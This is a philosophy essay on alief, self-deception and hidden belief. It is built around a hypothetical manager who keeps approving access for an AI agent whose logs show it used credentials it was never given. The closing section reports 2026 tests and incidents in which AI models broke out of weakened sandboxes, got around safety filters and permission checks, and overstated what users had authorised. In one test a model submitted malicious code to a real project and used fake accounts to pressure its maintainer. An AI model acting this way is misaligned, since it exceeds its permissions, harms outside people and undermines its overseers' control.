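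Gendler contrasts alief with what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief. Price described a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who walks under it without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Gendler doubts that anyone could drop an alief so easily. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross it, certain that it would hold, but she would still shudder. We could apply the same test to Mara in a week when an important contract depends on the agent. Her unease is more like half-belief if she approves the agent's requests that week without any discomfort, and more like alief if she rushes to approve them but still tenses.

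The "not poison" label is Gendler's main reason for thinking that alief isn't imagination either. To imagine something is to treat it as true for the purposes of the imagining, and if the label makes people imagine anything, it should be a drink without poison. They might first imagine poison and then cancel the thought, but Gendler can't see why a cancelled thought would make them hesitate. We can also imagine almost anything we like, whereas nobody can simply decide to stop finding the Skywalk frightening. Finally, there is nothing wrong with believing that a bridge is safe while imagining its collapse, but Gendler thinks something is amiss in someone who believes it is safe and alieves that it isn't, because her reactions and beliefs don't cohere.

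Gendler's most technical argument is about wording. A person may keep firmly in mind that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same drinks, yet the two phrases can activate very different aliefs. Gendler thinks imagination doesn't work like this, because someone who imagines one thing while aware that it is the same as another thereby imagines both. This argument is less convincing than the one about the bottles, because someone who knows that steak is cow muscle may still imagine dinner differently depending on which words she hears.

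Gendler also relied on priming experiments, in which exposure to certain words seemed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, people who had made sentences from words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked more slowly to the elevator afterwards. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce that result, which weakens her claim that alief drives much everyday behaviour but doesn't affect her argument from the Skywalk and the bottles.

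### Believing the system is sound and alieving danger

The more obvious way to apply alief to Mara is to say that she believes her agent is sound and alieves that it is dangerous. When a request for wider access appears on her screen, she thinks of the agent using credentials it was never given, feels dread, and hesitates over the button. Even then, she can sincerely think that the agent's use of those credentials was a glitch. Seeing the auditor's name on her phone might set off a similar reaction, and she might let the call ring out before she has thought about it.

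But an alief doesn't easily explain why Mara keeps her files elsewhere, which takes planning. She has to choose another drive, copy the files over and remember to save new ones there. An alief explains even less easily why she advises a friend at another company to hold off installing the agent. She isn't looking at an access request then, and she has to apply what she thinks about her own system to someone else's. One could reply that thoughts activate aliefs too, and that talking about the agent is enough to bring back the dread. That might make her sound nervous on the phone, but she would still have to decide what her friend should do.

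Mara's refusal to take an even-money bet on the audit is a bigger problem, because Gendler treats betting as a sign of belief. A frightened visitor to the Skywalk would happily bet that it will hold. Unless Mara just dislikes gambling on her workplace, her refusal is evidence that she doesn't believe the system is sound, which would mean this isn't a case of full belief plus a discordant alief.

### Believing the system is dangerous and alieving trust

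Alternatively, Mara may believe that the agent is misaligned but alieve that she can trust it, because it talks like a friend. It writes to her all day, thanks her and apologizes for delays. When its next request arrives, she pictures a helpful colleague, feels warmly toward it and is ready to say yes.

In one of Gendler's examples, she sets her watch five minutes fast and hurries because of it, although she knows the right time. In another, a shopper who knows that a $9.99 scarf costs almost ten dollars may alieve that it costs nine. Similarly, Mara could know that an agent's good manners are no evidence of its goals and still respond to them.

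This version explains why she grants the access, which is the most consequential thing she does. It also suggests an experiment. Her company could replace the agent's messages with a plain form that lists the permissions it wants. If Mara began to turn down requests that she would have approved before, the friendly wording was probably affecting her decisions, since the risks would be the same. (A form might also make her read the list more carefully, so the company should give her the same list alongside the friendly messages for comparison.)

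This view has difficulty explaining Mara's denial. If she believed that the agent was misaligned and merely alieved trust, she ought to say so when a colleague asked, and perhaps add that she can't think why she keeps giving in to it. Rozin's participants behaved much like that. *Head versus heart* notes that people in such studies often laugh at themselves or almost apologize for their reluctance. Mara isn't embarrassed by her trust in the agent, and she defends it with an argument about the logs. To maintain that she believes P, we would have to add that she hides the belief from herself. That would go beyond alief as Gendler uses it, because Gendler explains self-deception as a kind of pretence. Doggett, however, asks in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler* whether she should explain it as alief instead.

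People do have mixed reactions, so Mara could even have both aliefs, dread when she reads the list of permissions and trust when she reads the message above it. But if we allow two opposite aliefs and leave open which belief goes with them, we can account for almost anything she might do. We then learn very little from the explanation unless we can check separately what triggers each reaction.

### Why Mara is unlike a visitor to the Skywalk

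Gendler says that her cases do not involve self-deception. People who deceive themselves are reluctant to admit a belief that conflicts with their behaviour, whereas a visitor to the Skywalk readily says that the floor is safe. The visitor also hasn't talked herself into being afraid. Mara resembles the visitor in readily saying that her system is sound. But her explanation of the logs may be a rationalization. If so, she has talked herself into the opinion that Gendler's theory would count as her belief.

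Gendler also rules out doubt, because people in doubt would be relieved to learn that nothing bad had happened. Nobody is relieved at the end of a horror film that the monster stayed on the screen. Rozin also had people throw darts at photographs of faces, and Gendler points out that someone who hits a friend's picture isn't relieved to find the friend unharmed. If a full audit cleared Mara's agent and she were greatly relieved, she had probably been in some doubt about it. But she might just be relieved that the auditor would stop calling, so we would want to know whether she then moved her files back. In a footnote, Gendler also distinguishes her cases from Schwitzgebel's in-between beliefs, which arise from things like gradual forgetting, changes of mood and not thinking a matter through, as may well be true of Mara.

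The Skywalk visitor and Mara differ most in their evidence. Engineers built the Skywalk to hold, other people are standing on it, and the visitor's fear responds to a misleading view. Mara's evidence is the logs and the auditor's warning, and her unease fits them better than her denial does. Calling her unease an alief makes it sound like the part of her mind she should correct. Gendler ends her paper by agreeing with Aristotle that to live well, we must bring our habits into line with our reflective beliefs. That is good advice for someone frightened of glass floors, but if Mara followed it, she would learn to approve access requests without unease.

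Her unease could still fit the evidence by luck. Perhaps the auditor is stern and Mara would feel the same dread if he called about her parking space. We could check by looking at what makes her tense. If requests for credentials worry her much more than similarly worded requests for a printer, her reaction is probably sensitive to what the agent did. If every message from the agent makes her tense, her reaction is more like the one people have to the cyanide label.

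### Reactions that track evidence

Automatic reactions are not always less accurate than considered opinions. Schwitzgebel made this point using the example of his habit of driving to a new parking lot, and Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, supports it with experiments. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks, two of which offer large early wins but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, and to favour the good ones, before they could report any difference between them. By about the fiftieth card, the average player had a hunch, and by about the eightieth, most could explain it.

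Tiago Maia and James McClelland later argued that Bechara's questions were too crude and that players knew more at the start than he had thought. They agreed, though, that people can choose well without first consulting that knowledge consciously. On either account, Mara's case is only partly similar, because she has already read the logs and heard a warning in plain English, whereas the players were uneasy before they could say anything about the decks.

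Another of Nagel's examples is closer to Mara's situation. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack used a method like Festinger and Carlsmith's, paying people a little or a lot to express a view they hadn't held, but also measured automatic attitudes. A low payment changed what people said they thought, but not their automatic attitudes. People who want their opinions to match their own words can therefore end up with less accurate opinions. If Mara tells her colleagues that it was a glitch, and they are pleased to hear it, her considered view may gradually shift to match while her unease stays the same. Nagel says nobody knows how far the laboratory result applies to ordinary life, although she suspects that small social rewards sometimes have this effect.

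Automatic reactions can also go wrong. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio showed white Americans a long stream of images that included many pairings of Black people with positive words and images, and of white people with negative ones. The participants didn't notice the pattern, but afterwards a standard test no longer found the usual bias in their automatic responses, and the effect lasted at least two days. Their answers to questions about race hadn't changed. Reducing prejudice is good, but the result also means that repeated pairings can alter people's reactions without giving them any reason to change their minds. Months of pleasant messages from the agent might reduce Mara's unease in the same way, without teaching her anything about whether it was safe.

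Gendler could respond that a reaction which tracks evidence this well is really a belief, since she sometimes treats sensitivity to evidence as the mark of belief. Nagel raises this possibility and points out that it is hard to reconcile with Gendler's other requirement, that beliefs should be consistent with a person's considered view. The two requirements give opposite results for Mara. Her unease is sensitive to the evidence but inconsistent with her considered view, which is a denial that doesn't respond well to the evidence.

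### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Eric Mandelbaum, who defended stored beliefs with Quilty-Dunn, had earlier argued that alief is either nothing new or not useful. In *Against Alief*, he asks whether the representational part of an alief is a proposition, something that can be true or false and can serve as a premise. If it is, he can't see how aliefs differ from beliefs, because every feature in Gendler's definition of alief seems to apply to beliefs too. Someone who believes that there is a tiger in her bed will be afraid and get ready to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious, activated by something in a person's surroundings, and either occurrent or dispositional.

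If instead the alief is only a chain of associated ideas, Mandelbaum thinks it can't explain what Rozin's participants did. A participant might think of cyanide, then of danger, then of avoiding something, but nothing in that series connects the danger to one particular bottle rather than to anything else in the room. He contrasts the participants' behavior with a study in which people who held a warm cup of coffee became friendlier in general, not just toward the cup. (Other researchers have also failed to repeat that finding, but he needs it only to illustrate how a mere association would affect behavior.) To avoid the right bottle, the participant has to think something like "that is cyanide", which is a proposition.

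He adds that people draw inferences from these states. According to research by George Newman and colleagues, people will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but washing the clothes removes much of the extra value. Few people would say that George Clooney leaves an essence in his sweaters, but buyers seem to combine some such idea with what they know about washing, and infer that the essence has gone. A pleasant association with Clooney wouldn't explain the drop in value, since the sweater is still his after it is washed.

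Both arguments apply to Mara. She is uneasy about this agent, but not about the photocopier that was in the room when she read the logs. She also seems to draw inferences, such as that her friend should wait and that an audit might go badly. On Mandelbaum's view, these facts suggest that she has an unconscious belief that the system is misaligned as well as a conscious belief that it isn't. He accepts that people have contradictory beliefs, which Gendler had hoped to avoid saying.

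Gendler can resist the claim that aliefs with propositional content would just be beliefs. She allows that an alief may represent something propositionally, but distinguishes it from belief by the person's attitude to the content, since to believe something is to accept it as true. According to Nagel, the two most important features of alief in Gendler's account are that it doesn't have to be accurate in the way a belief should be and that it can lead to action without a desire. Mandelbaum's comparison with the tiger addresses neither feature directly.

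At the end of his paper, he says he would accept alief as a new kind of state if someone found aliefs with propositional content that persisted while beliefs changed in response to the facts. He doubts that the two differ so clearly, because beliefs often resist evidence too. Members of a doomsday cult, for example, may become more confident after a prophecy fails. Mara is a poor example for Gendler to use here, because the log entries and the warning have hardly affected her stated belief and may have caused her unease.

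### Whether alief is a single state

Doggett doubts that the three parts of an alief add up to one thing. Using an image from Leibniz, he asks whether an alief is like a single sheep or like a flock. In his example, Gendler had left her wallet at home, so she borrowed cash from a friend, and then reached into her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. Everyone can agree that she noticed the money, felt that she should keep it safe and began a familiar movement. Doggett asks what we add by saying that these made up a single state.

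Gendler had anticipated this worry in *Alief and Belief*, where she replied that we may need three words to describe an alief only because our vocabulary is poor, and that the more familiar states may have developed out of such packages. An infant might begin with something like "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink" and only later develop separate beliefs and desires. Doggett finds the idea interesting but still wants to know what the unity of an alief explains. Mandelbaum similarly argues that on the Skywalk the feeling explains the fear and the readied movement explains the stepping back, which leaves nothing for the alief as a whole to explain.

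Mara feels tense and then grants the access, so she can have the emotional part of an alief without acting on it. This doesn't refute Gendler, because the behavioural part is only a readiness to act, which Mara can override. But if her dread does come with a readiness to refuse, she should at least be slower to approve the requests that make her tense. Her company could check this from the times in its approval records. If she approves those requests as fast as any others, there is little reason to think she has more than a feeling.

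Research on fear of spiders raises a related problem. Nagel describes a study by Peter de Jong and colleagues, who found no significant difference between people with and without a spider phobia on several tests of automatic attitudes. The researchers concluded that both groups have the same negative associations, and that people without the phobia are better at overriding them. Similarly, a colleague who calmly refuses the agent's requests and one who calmly approves them might both have Mara's alief. We would then have to explain the difference between the three by something else, perhaps how much each wants the agent's help or how willing each is to cause a delay.

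### Doing without alief

It may be possible to explain Gendler's examples one at a time, using states that everyone already accepts. The Skywalk visitor sees what looks like a drop and has a strong desire not to fall. Nagel suggests that some desires of this kind, such as the desire to avoid contamination, may be so inflexible that even the appearance of a threat triggers them. Gendler's search for her wallet looks like an ordinary habit. The cyanide label is harder to explain, but an unpleasant word can put people off a drink much as an ugly glass can. None of these explanations is obviously right. They also have little in common, but that is a disadvantage only if we have reason to think the examples share a cause.

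Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, makes a more general case against adding alief to our list of mental states. He argues that the reasons for adding it would be equally good reasons for adding many others, and that philosophers have overlooked how many distinctions they already have. One of these is between explicit judgments and implicit beliefs, which guide what people do even though they haven't put them into words. Thompson doesn't think a conflict between the two is mysterious enough to require a new kind of state.

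On this account, Mara judges that the system is sound but implicitly believes that it is misaligned. This explains her advice to her friend and her refusal of the bet better than alief does, because implicit beliefs can enter into reasoning. We could also test the account. Thompson says that people can become conscious of an implicit belief and report it when circumstances call for it. So Mara should say that the system is misaligned if she is asked in the right way, perhaps in private and with nothing at stake for her job. If no question ever led her to say so, Thompson would have to describe her differently.

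Gendler's main answer to proposals like this, in a companion paper that Doggett quotes, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, is that anyone who explains behaviour by belief, desire and pretence also needs something like alief. Doggett replies that in most of her explanations alief produces the behaviour by itself, so it isn't clear why the other states should need its help. Gendler suggests, only as a possibility, that these other states developed out of packages like the infant's. That would supply a reason, but it is a large claim about how minds develop.

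The same paper also describes alief more modestly, as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Mandelbaum's dilemma has less force against this version, because a tendency doesn't need to contain a proposition. But such a tendency is a disposition, and Schwitzgebel's account of belief already includes dispositions to feel and react. He and Gendler could then agree about everything Mara is inclined to do and feel, and disagree only about whether her dread when a request arrives should count toward her believing that the system is misaligned.

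## Hidden belief, pretense or sincere error

Dread alone doesn't explain Mara's precautions, which look more like those of someone who has reached a conclusion. Some philosophers would say she believes P and has hidden this from herself. Others would say she is simply wrong about the agent, because she wanted to be. Both answers are definite, unlike the view that she is somewhere in between, and they lead us to expect different behavior from her under pressure.

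### Two beliefs kept apart

When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually believes one thing and gets the victim to believe the opposite. If Mara deceives herself in the same way, she must believe both that the agent is misaligned and that it isn't. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, argues that this is possible, since a man may believe that he is bald and, separately, that he is not. But nothing the man could say or do would convince us that he believes the single claim that he is both bald and not bald. He can hold the two beliefs only as long as he doesn't put them together.

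Davidson's main example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows that his evidence points to a third failure. The thought is painful, so he has a motive to make himself expect to pass. He dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner, and he comes to believe that he will pass. Yet he has to remain aware of the bad evidence, because this awareness drives him to keep looking on the bright side. In the strongest cases, Davidson thinks, the unwelcome belief both causes and sustains the welcome one.

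Carlos normally follows what Davidson calls the requirement of total evidence, the rule of favouring whichever hypothesis is best supported by all the relevant evidence one has. He sets this rule aside when he thinks about the test. For Davidson, the irrational step is drawing a boundary that keeps the two beliefs apart. Carlos's wish to avoid pain causes the boundary, but it gives him no reason to think he will pass.

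According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson denies that this boundary creates two agents in one head. David Pears went further and proposed a subsystem, organised like a person, that wants the rest of the mind to hold the comforting belief. Porcher (2014), in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, repeats an objection by Mark Johnston, who asked why such a subsystem should be interested in the deception and whether it thinks it knows what the rest of the person had better believe. These questions don't arise for Davidson's boundary, but it also explains less. He calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" to describing irrational people coherently, and says that nobody discovers them by introspection. Saying only that Mara has a boundary between her two beliefs mostly repeats that she fails to put them together.

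If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that beliefs are stored in separate fragments, the division in Mara's mind would be a real feature of her memory, and experiments could look for it. Fragmentation also doesn't require a motive. Mara might have stored the auditor's warning and her own explanation separately just because she came to them in different settings. On Davidson's account, by contrast, her fear that the agent is misaligned must be part of what makes her believe that it isn't.

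His account also applies to her only if she recognised the logs as evidence of misalignment. Davidson gives an example of his own in which he made a mistake without deceiving himself. After a morning with a guide in a Kenyan national park, he remarked to his companion that the man had an oddly high voice, wore a skirt and was called Helen. It had not occurred to him that the guide was a woman. He calls his assumption stupid, but he hadn't deceived himself, because he had never considered the truth and rejected it. A manager who read that an agent had used someone else's credentials, and never wondered why, would be making the same kind of mistake. Mara's precautions suggest that she did wonder.

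### Believing it and sincerely denying it

Robert Audi thinks we can describe self-deception without contradictory beliefs. In a commentary published with Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997), he proposes that a self-deceived person knows or truly believes the unwelcome proposition at some level, but sincerely avows the opposite, meaning that they are ready to affirm it, aloud or to themselves. People usually believe what they avow, but Audi holds that they don't have to. On this view, Mara believes P. She is sincere when she thinks "it was a glitch", but that thought lacks most of the connections to feeling and action that a belief would have.

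This explains much of her behaviour. She protects her files, refuses the bet and warns her friend because she believes the system is misaligned, and she tells her colleagues otherwise because of the avowal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) attributes to Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández the related view that self-deceived people are wrong about their own minds. On this view, Mara believes P but thinks she believes it was a glitch. When a colleague asks for her opinion, she gives an honest but mistaken report of her own belief.

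The avowal view has more trouble explaining why Mara grants the access. Porcher points out that the view accounts for what self-deceived people say, but that they often act on their self-deceptions too, sometimes with dire consequences. Audi could reply that Mara approves requests to keep her actions in line with her words, and that refusing one would amount to an admission because her colleagues would ask why. This is plausible when other people are watching, but much less so if she also approves requests late at night that nobody will ever ask her about.

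Kevin Lynch objects that people who hold the true belief and merely say otherwise hardly seem deceived. Their condition seems closer to what Longeway calls escapism, which is avoiding the thought of what one believes. Audi's description of Mara could still be correct even if "self-deception" is the wrong name for her condition.

### Pretending that the system is sound

Gendler has an account of self-deception that is separate from her work on alief. Doggett quotes its central claim that a person who is self-deceived about not-P pretends that not-P, often while believing P and not believing not-P. Gendler means pretending in the sense of imagining or make-believe, not putting on an act for other people. The pretense is so vivid, and guides so much of what the person does, that it largely plays the role of a belief. So Mara might imagine throughout her working day that the agent is sound, while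 still believing that it is misaligned. This explains the access better than Audi's view does, because people act on what they imagine as well as talking about it.

Gendler takes from David Velleman the idea that belief aims at truth, and she argues that self-deception can't produce a belief because it doesn't aim at truth. Porcher replies that she has confused a state with the process that led to it. Even if beliefs are supposed to be true, the process that forms them can go wrong, for example because of a strong wish. By Gendler's reasoning, someone who flatters himself that he is an excellent driver wouldn't really believe it. Velleman himself allows that people can induce false beliefs in themselves. Porcher seems right, but he has shown only that Mara's attitude could be a belief, and it might still be a pretense.

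Porcher's other criticism is stronger. Someone who imagines that he has won a hundred million dollars may look at luxury apartments online to enjoy the daydream. Someone who believes it may call an estate agent, pay a deposit and stop going to work. Granting an AI agent wider access to a company's accounts is more like paying the deposit. Porcher also uses Neil Van Leeuwen's argument that people act on imaginings only against a background of beliefs about their real situation. A child will pour imaginary tea over a carpet because she believes the pot is empty. If Mara believed the agent was misaligned, it is hard to see what other belief would make giving it real access as part of a game seem harmless.

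Doggett's objection to Gendler is that pretense doesn't explain irrationality. Bob, a six-year-old obsessed with trolls, acts like a troll all day and thinks of rotting flesh when he considers what to eat. His pretense is vivid and guides nearly everything he does, though he believes he is a person. Bob isn't irrational, but Alan is. Alan is a bad writer who judges other people's writing well, yet he tells everyone that his own is great and badgers Oxford University Press to publish his collected papers. If Gendler is right, Alan is pretending just as Bob is, so the pretense can't be what makes Alan irrational.

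Gendler could answer that Alan wrongly thinks he believes his work is great, while Bob knows what he believes. Mara is like Alan in this respect, and would probably be offended if someone told her that she was playing a game. But this answer relies mainly on her mistake about her own mind, which Funkhouser and Fernández can describe without mentioning pretense.

Doggett asks whether Gendler might do better to explain self-deception as alief. By her own account, people violate no norm when they believe one thing and imagine another, but something is amiss when they alieve the opposite of what they believe. On this view, Alan would be irrational because he alieves that his work is great while believing that it is no good. Bob would only be pretending to be a troll, because he can start whenever he likes and nobody can alieve at will. Doggett also asks exactly which norms Alan violates. Alief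 doesn't fit Mara very well, because she can defend her explanation of the logs when a colleague challenges it, and people can't easily draw arguments from an alief.

The philosopher Xintong Wei argues that self-deception is a process that often starts with pretense and, if it succeeds, always ends in a belief or a similar attitude. Pretense is normally quarantined, meaning it has little effect outside the game. But Mara might first have said "glitch" just to get through an awkward meeting, and come to believe it after saying it several more times. Doggett mentions a similar case, in which a man acts as if his partner is faithful so that the neighbours won't think otherwise, and ends up deceiving himself. If Wei is right, Gendler's pretense account could fit Mara in the week after the warning but no longer fit her three months later.

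### A false belief and a suspicion

Mele thinks that philosophers have made self-deception mysterious by modelling it on lying to someone else. To be deceived can just mean to be mistaken, as when someone says "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car". On his account Mara believes that the agent is sound, and she doesn't believe P at any level. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

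1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a biased way because of some motive.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than by some freakish route.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite belief more strongly.

Mele doesn't think the fourth condition is always necessary, because someone might search so selectively that the evidence she finds favours the false belief, even though much better evidence against it was easy to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later responded to critics by adding two more conditions, that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she reaches her belief by critical reflection that she wrongly thinks is properly directed.

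In another of his examples of this bias, Sam's wife, Sally, comes home late and makes excuses to go out, and a friend has seen her at a theatre and a bar with a Mr. Jones. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so these public meetings are a sign of innocence. Mara could similarly reason that an agent with something to hide would not have left the stolen credentials in its logs. Both treat evidence against what they want to believe as evidence for it, and neither needs to intend any deception.

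Mele supports this with an experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but the men showed no such pattern. When the article described a milder danger, the women who consumed a lot were as convinced as the others. Women who consumed a lot may have searched harder for flaws in the more frightening article, or read it less carefully. Either way, we needn't suppose that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it.

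Mele explains conflicted behaviour by suspicion. He discusses Amélie Rorty's example of Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist who ignores her own obvious symptoms of cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes affectionate letters that hint at farewell. She may believe both that she doesn't have cancer and that there is a significant chance she does. Many people with no such symptoms write wills because of smaller risks. Mara's precautions with her files could have the same explanation.

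Mele also doubts the experiments psychologists have used to detect hidden beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim found that some people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice still had the skin response that usually goes with recognising it. They concluded that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it wasn't. Mele replies that the body may react to a familiar sound before the person has formed a belief about it, and that other researchers got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. Mara's tension is weak evidence of a hidden belief for the same reason.

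In another study, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. They then told some participants that tolerating the cold for longer on a second trial would indicate a healthy heart, and told others that tolerating it for less time would. People tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of those who denied it also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele argues that this extra belief explains nothing, since wanting a healthy heart and knowing what would indicate one were enough to produce the shift. So Mara may have a purpose in dodging the auditor's calls without believing, even unconsciously, that she is dodging them.

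In *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, Porcher (2012) argues that a wish alone can't explain avoidance. Someone who wants a journal to accept his paper has no reason to avoid bad news about it unless some part of his mind registers that the journal might reject it. Mele can accept this, since he allows for suspicion. Porcher then asks what a suspicion is. If it is a belief that there is a significant chance of P, Porcher follows Paul Noordhof in doubting that Mara's confident belief would survive alongside it for long. If it is some other kind of state, Mele has introduced a second attitude to explain the conflict, much as Audi and Gendler do. Porcher concludes that we can't accurately ascribe either belief to self-deceived people, and so returns to in-between belief.

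Mele has a good answer if he treats suspicion as a matter of degree. A person whose credence in P is 0.2 has a credence of 0.8 that P is false, and most of us hold opinions with about that much confidence for years. But the bet then becomes a problem for him, because he says readers who prefer degrees should take "believes" to mean a confidence greater than 0.5. Unless Mara has another reason for refusing the even-money bet on the audit, her confidence that the agent is sound is no more than 0.5, and by Mele's own measure she doesn't believe it is.

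### A prize, the auditor and her family

A better test than that bet would offer Mara a large prize and no possible loss. Raising the stakes of the bet would not help, because someone who is 70% sure that the agent is sound might still refuse to stake her house on it. Mara would instead choose privately between winning $50,000 if a full audit clears the agent and winning $50,000 if the audit finds it misaligned. If the audit is accurate and her credence in P is *c*, her expected winnings are $50,000 × (1 − *c*) for the first option and $50,000 × *c* for the second. She should choose the second if *c* is above 0.5, however cautious she is about money.

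The table shows what each view predicts if she is offered the prize, if the auditor catches her in a room she can't easily leave, and if the agent is about to take over something her family's safety depends on, such as the drug orders at her daughter's hospital.

| | The prize | The auditor | Her family |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes P and its opposite, separately | Could choose either | Loses one of the beliefs, perhaps suddenly, if she considers them together | Protects them if the danger brings her belief in P into play |
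| She believes P and avows the opposite | Chooses "misaligned" | Keeps denying it, but could admit it without new evidence | Protects them at once |
| She believes P and pretends the opposite | Chooses "misaligned" | Drops the pretense if the questions go deep enough | Protects them at once |
| She falsely believes the agent is sound, but has a suspicion | Chooses "sound" | Argues about the logs, and gives way if the evidence becomes too strong | Takes precautions and looks at the evidence again |

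The prize separates Mele's view from Audi's and Gendler's most clearly, but a choice of "misaligned" would be more informative than a choice of "sound". If Mara chose "misaligned" with nobody watching, it would be very hard to maintain that she believes the agent is sound. If she chose "sound", she might believe it, or she might find that even a private choice felt too much like a confession. She refused the ordinary bet, which gives us some reason to expect her to choose "misaligned".

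Even a slight suspicion would justify Mara in protecting her family, so whether she does is weaker evidence of what she believed than what she does beforehand. Mele thinks that bias depends on how bad each possible mistake seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and needs a lot of evidence before he will believe that exploited farmers produce it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility by being wrong, he would be more alert to the same evidence, even though he still hoped that the farmers were not exploited. By the same reasoning, if Mara does not yet believe P, a threat to her daughter should make her recheck the logs, and she may honestly change her mind. If she already believed P, she could call the hospital without opening them. Once the danger had passed, someone who had been hiding a belief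 could go back to saying "glitch" more easily than someone whom the logs had just convinced.

The encyclopedia has an example similar to Mara's trouble with the auditor. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her. Mele's critics say she knows how badly she is doing, while his defenders say a suspicion would be enough to make her run. Both sides can explain why she avoids the evidence, so we learn more from a case where avoiding it is impossible. Suppose the auditor puts the logs in front of Mara, next to the message in which she told her friend not to install the agent. Davidson holds that two contradictory beliefs can't both survive once the boundary between them disappears. He would expect Mara to give up one belief or find some way not to look at the two documents together. On Mele's view, Mara has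 an opinion to defend, and she might reasonably say she was only being careful on her friend's behalf.

None of these tests easily distinguishes Audi's view from Gendler's, because both say that Mara believes P. How she handles access requests when she is alone is more useful evidence. If she is absorbed in a pretense, as Gendler's view suggests, she might approve them even without an audience, but the avowal in Audi's view gives her little reason to.

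Mara's refusal of the bet counts against Mele, and her granting the access counts against Audi and, less strongly, against Gendler. Davidson's view fits everything Mara does, but it would also have fitted if she had taken the bet and refused the access, so the fit is only weak support for his view unless we can say in advance which belief will guide her in which situation. The theory of fragments could do better if psychologists learned what brings each fragment into use.

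### Whether hidden states are shaped like beliefs

All these philosophers assume that Mara had some definite attitude to P before anyone tested her. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question this kind of assumption ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). They argue that the unconscious mind is a mass of dispositions that don't divide neatly into beliefs, desires and feelings, and that when someone consciously judges that she believes something, she is building a simplified model of this mass, much as a scientist models a messy system. They contrast this with our tendency to think of unconscious mental states as fish that have the same shapes deep in the sea as they have at the surface. The image comes from John Searle, who also rejected this way of thinking.

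Crane and Farkas give the example of Sally (not Sam's wife), who is trying to work out what she believes about the moral status of animals. She knows how farms treat dairy cows and is certain that cows can suffer, but she buys milk for her children and likes cheese. After thinking about this, she might conclude that she doesn't believe animals matter enough for her to change her habits, or she could just as well conclude from the same facts that she does, and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas think there may be no fact about whether she has discovered her belief or made up her mind. They accept that some cases are clearly discovery, as when someone asks himself what the German word for "hope" is and the answer comes to him.

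Suppose Mara finally tells the auditor, "I think I've known for months." Davidson, Audi and Gendler could all say she has discovered a belief she already had. Mele would say she has only now changed her mind and is misremembering how she felt. If Crane and Farkas are right, both descriptions may be too definite. They would also warn us against explaining everything she does by her beliefs. She may avoid the auditor because she dislikes him, and grant the access partly because she has grown fond of the agent. Like them, Schwitzgebel describes people by their dispositions, but Crane and Farkas think he is too quick to sort those dispositions by how well they fit a belief.

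The tests would still be worth running, since which prize Mara would choose is a fact about her whether or not we call it a sign of belief. Her case may also be more settled than Sally's. Sally's question is broad and partly moral, and she could think about it for years without learning anything that would decide it. Mara's question is why one system used credentials that nobody had given it, so she is more likely to have had an answer before the auditor asked.

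## Telling rationalization from reasonable doubt about an AI system

If Mara's explanation is a rationalization, we would expect a fair-minded person with the same logs to explain them differently, or at least to be less sure. Mele's account of self-deception similarly requires, in the usual case, that her evidence favour P. It isn't obvious that it does, because software often goes wrong and well-informed people still disagree about what bad behaviour by an AI system shows.

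### What tests and incidents showed in 2026

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though once outside, they misbehaved far less than earlier models had. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Mara's logs record the same kind of act, so how much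 they should surprise her depends heavily on which model her company runs.

Such behaviour seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports the results of monitoring its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model did this to finish the user's task, and found no overtly malicious actions. But the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

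The worst of these incidents happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, which AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but nobody came to harm.

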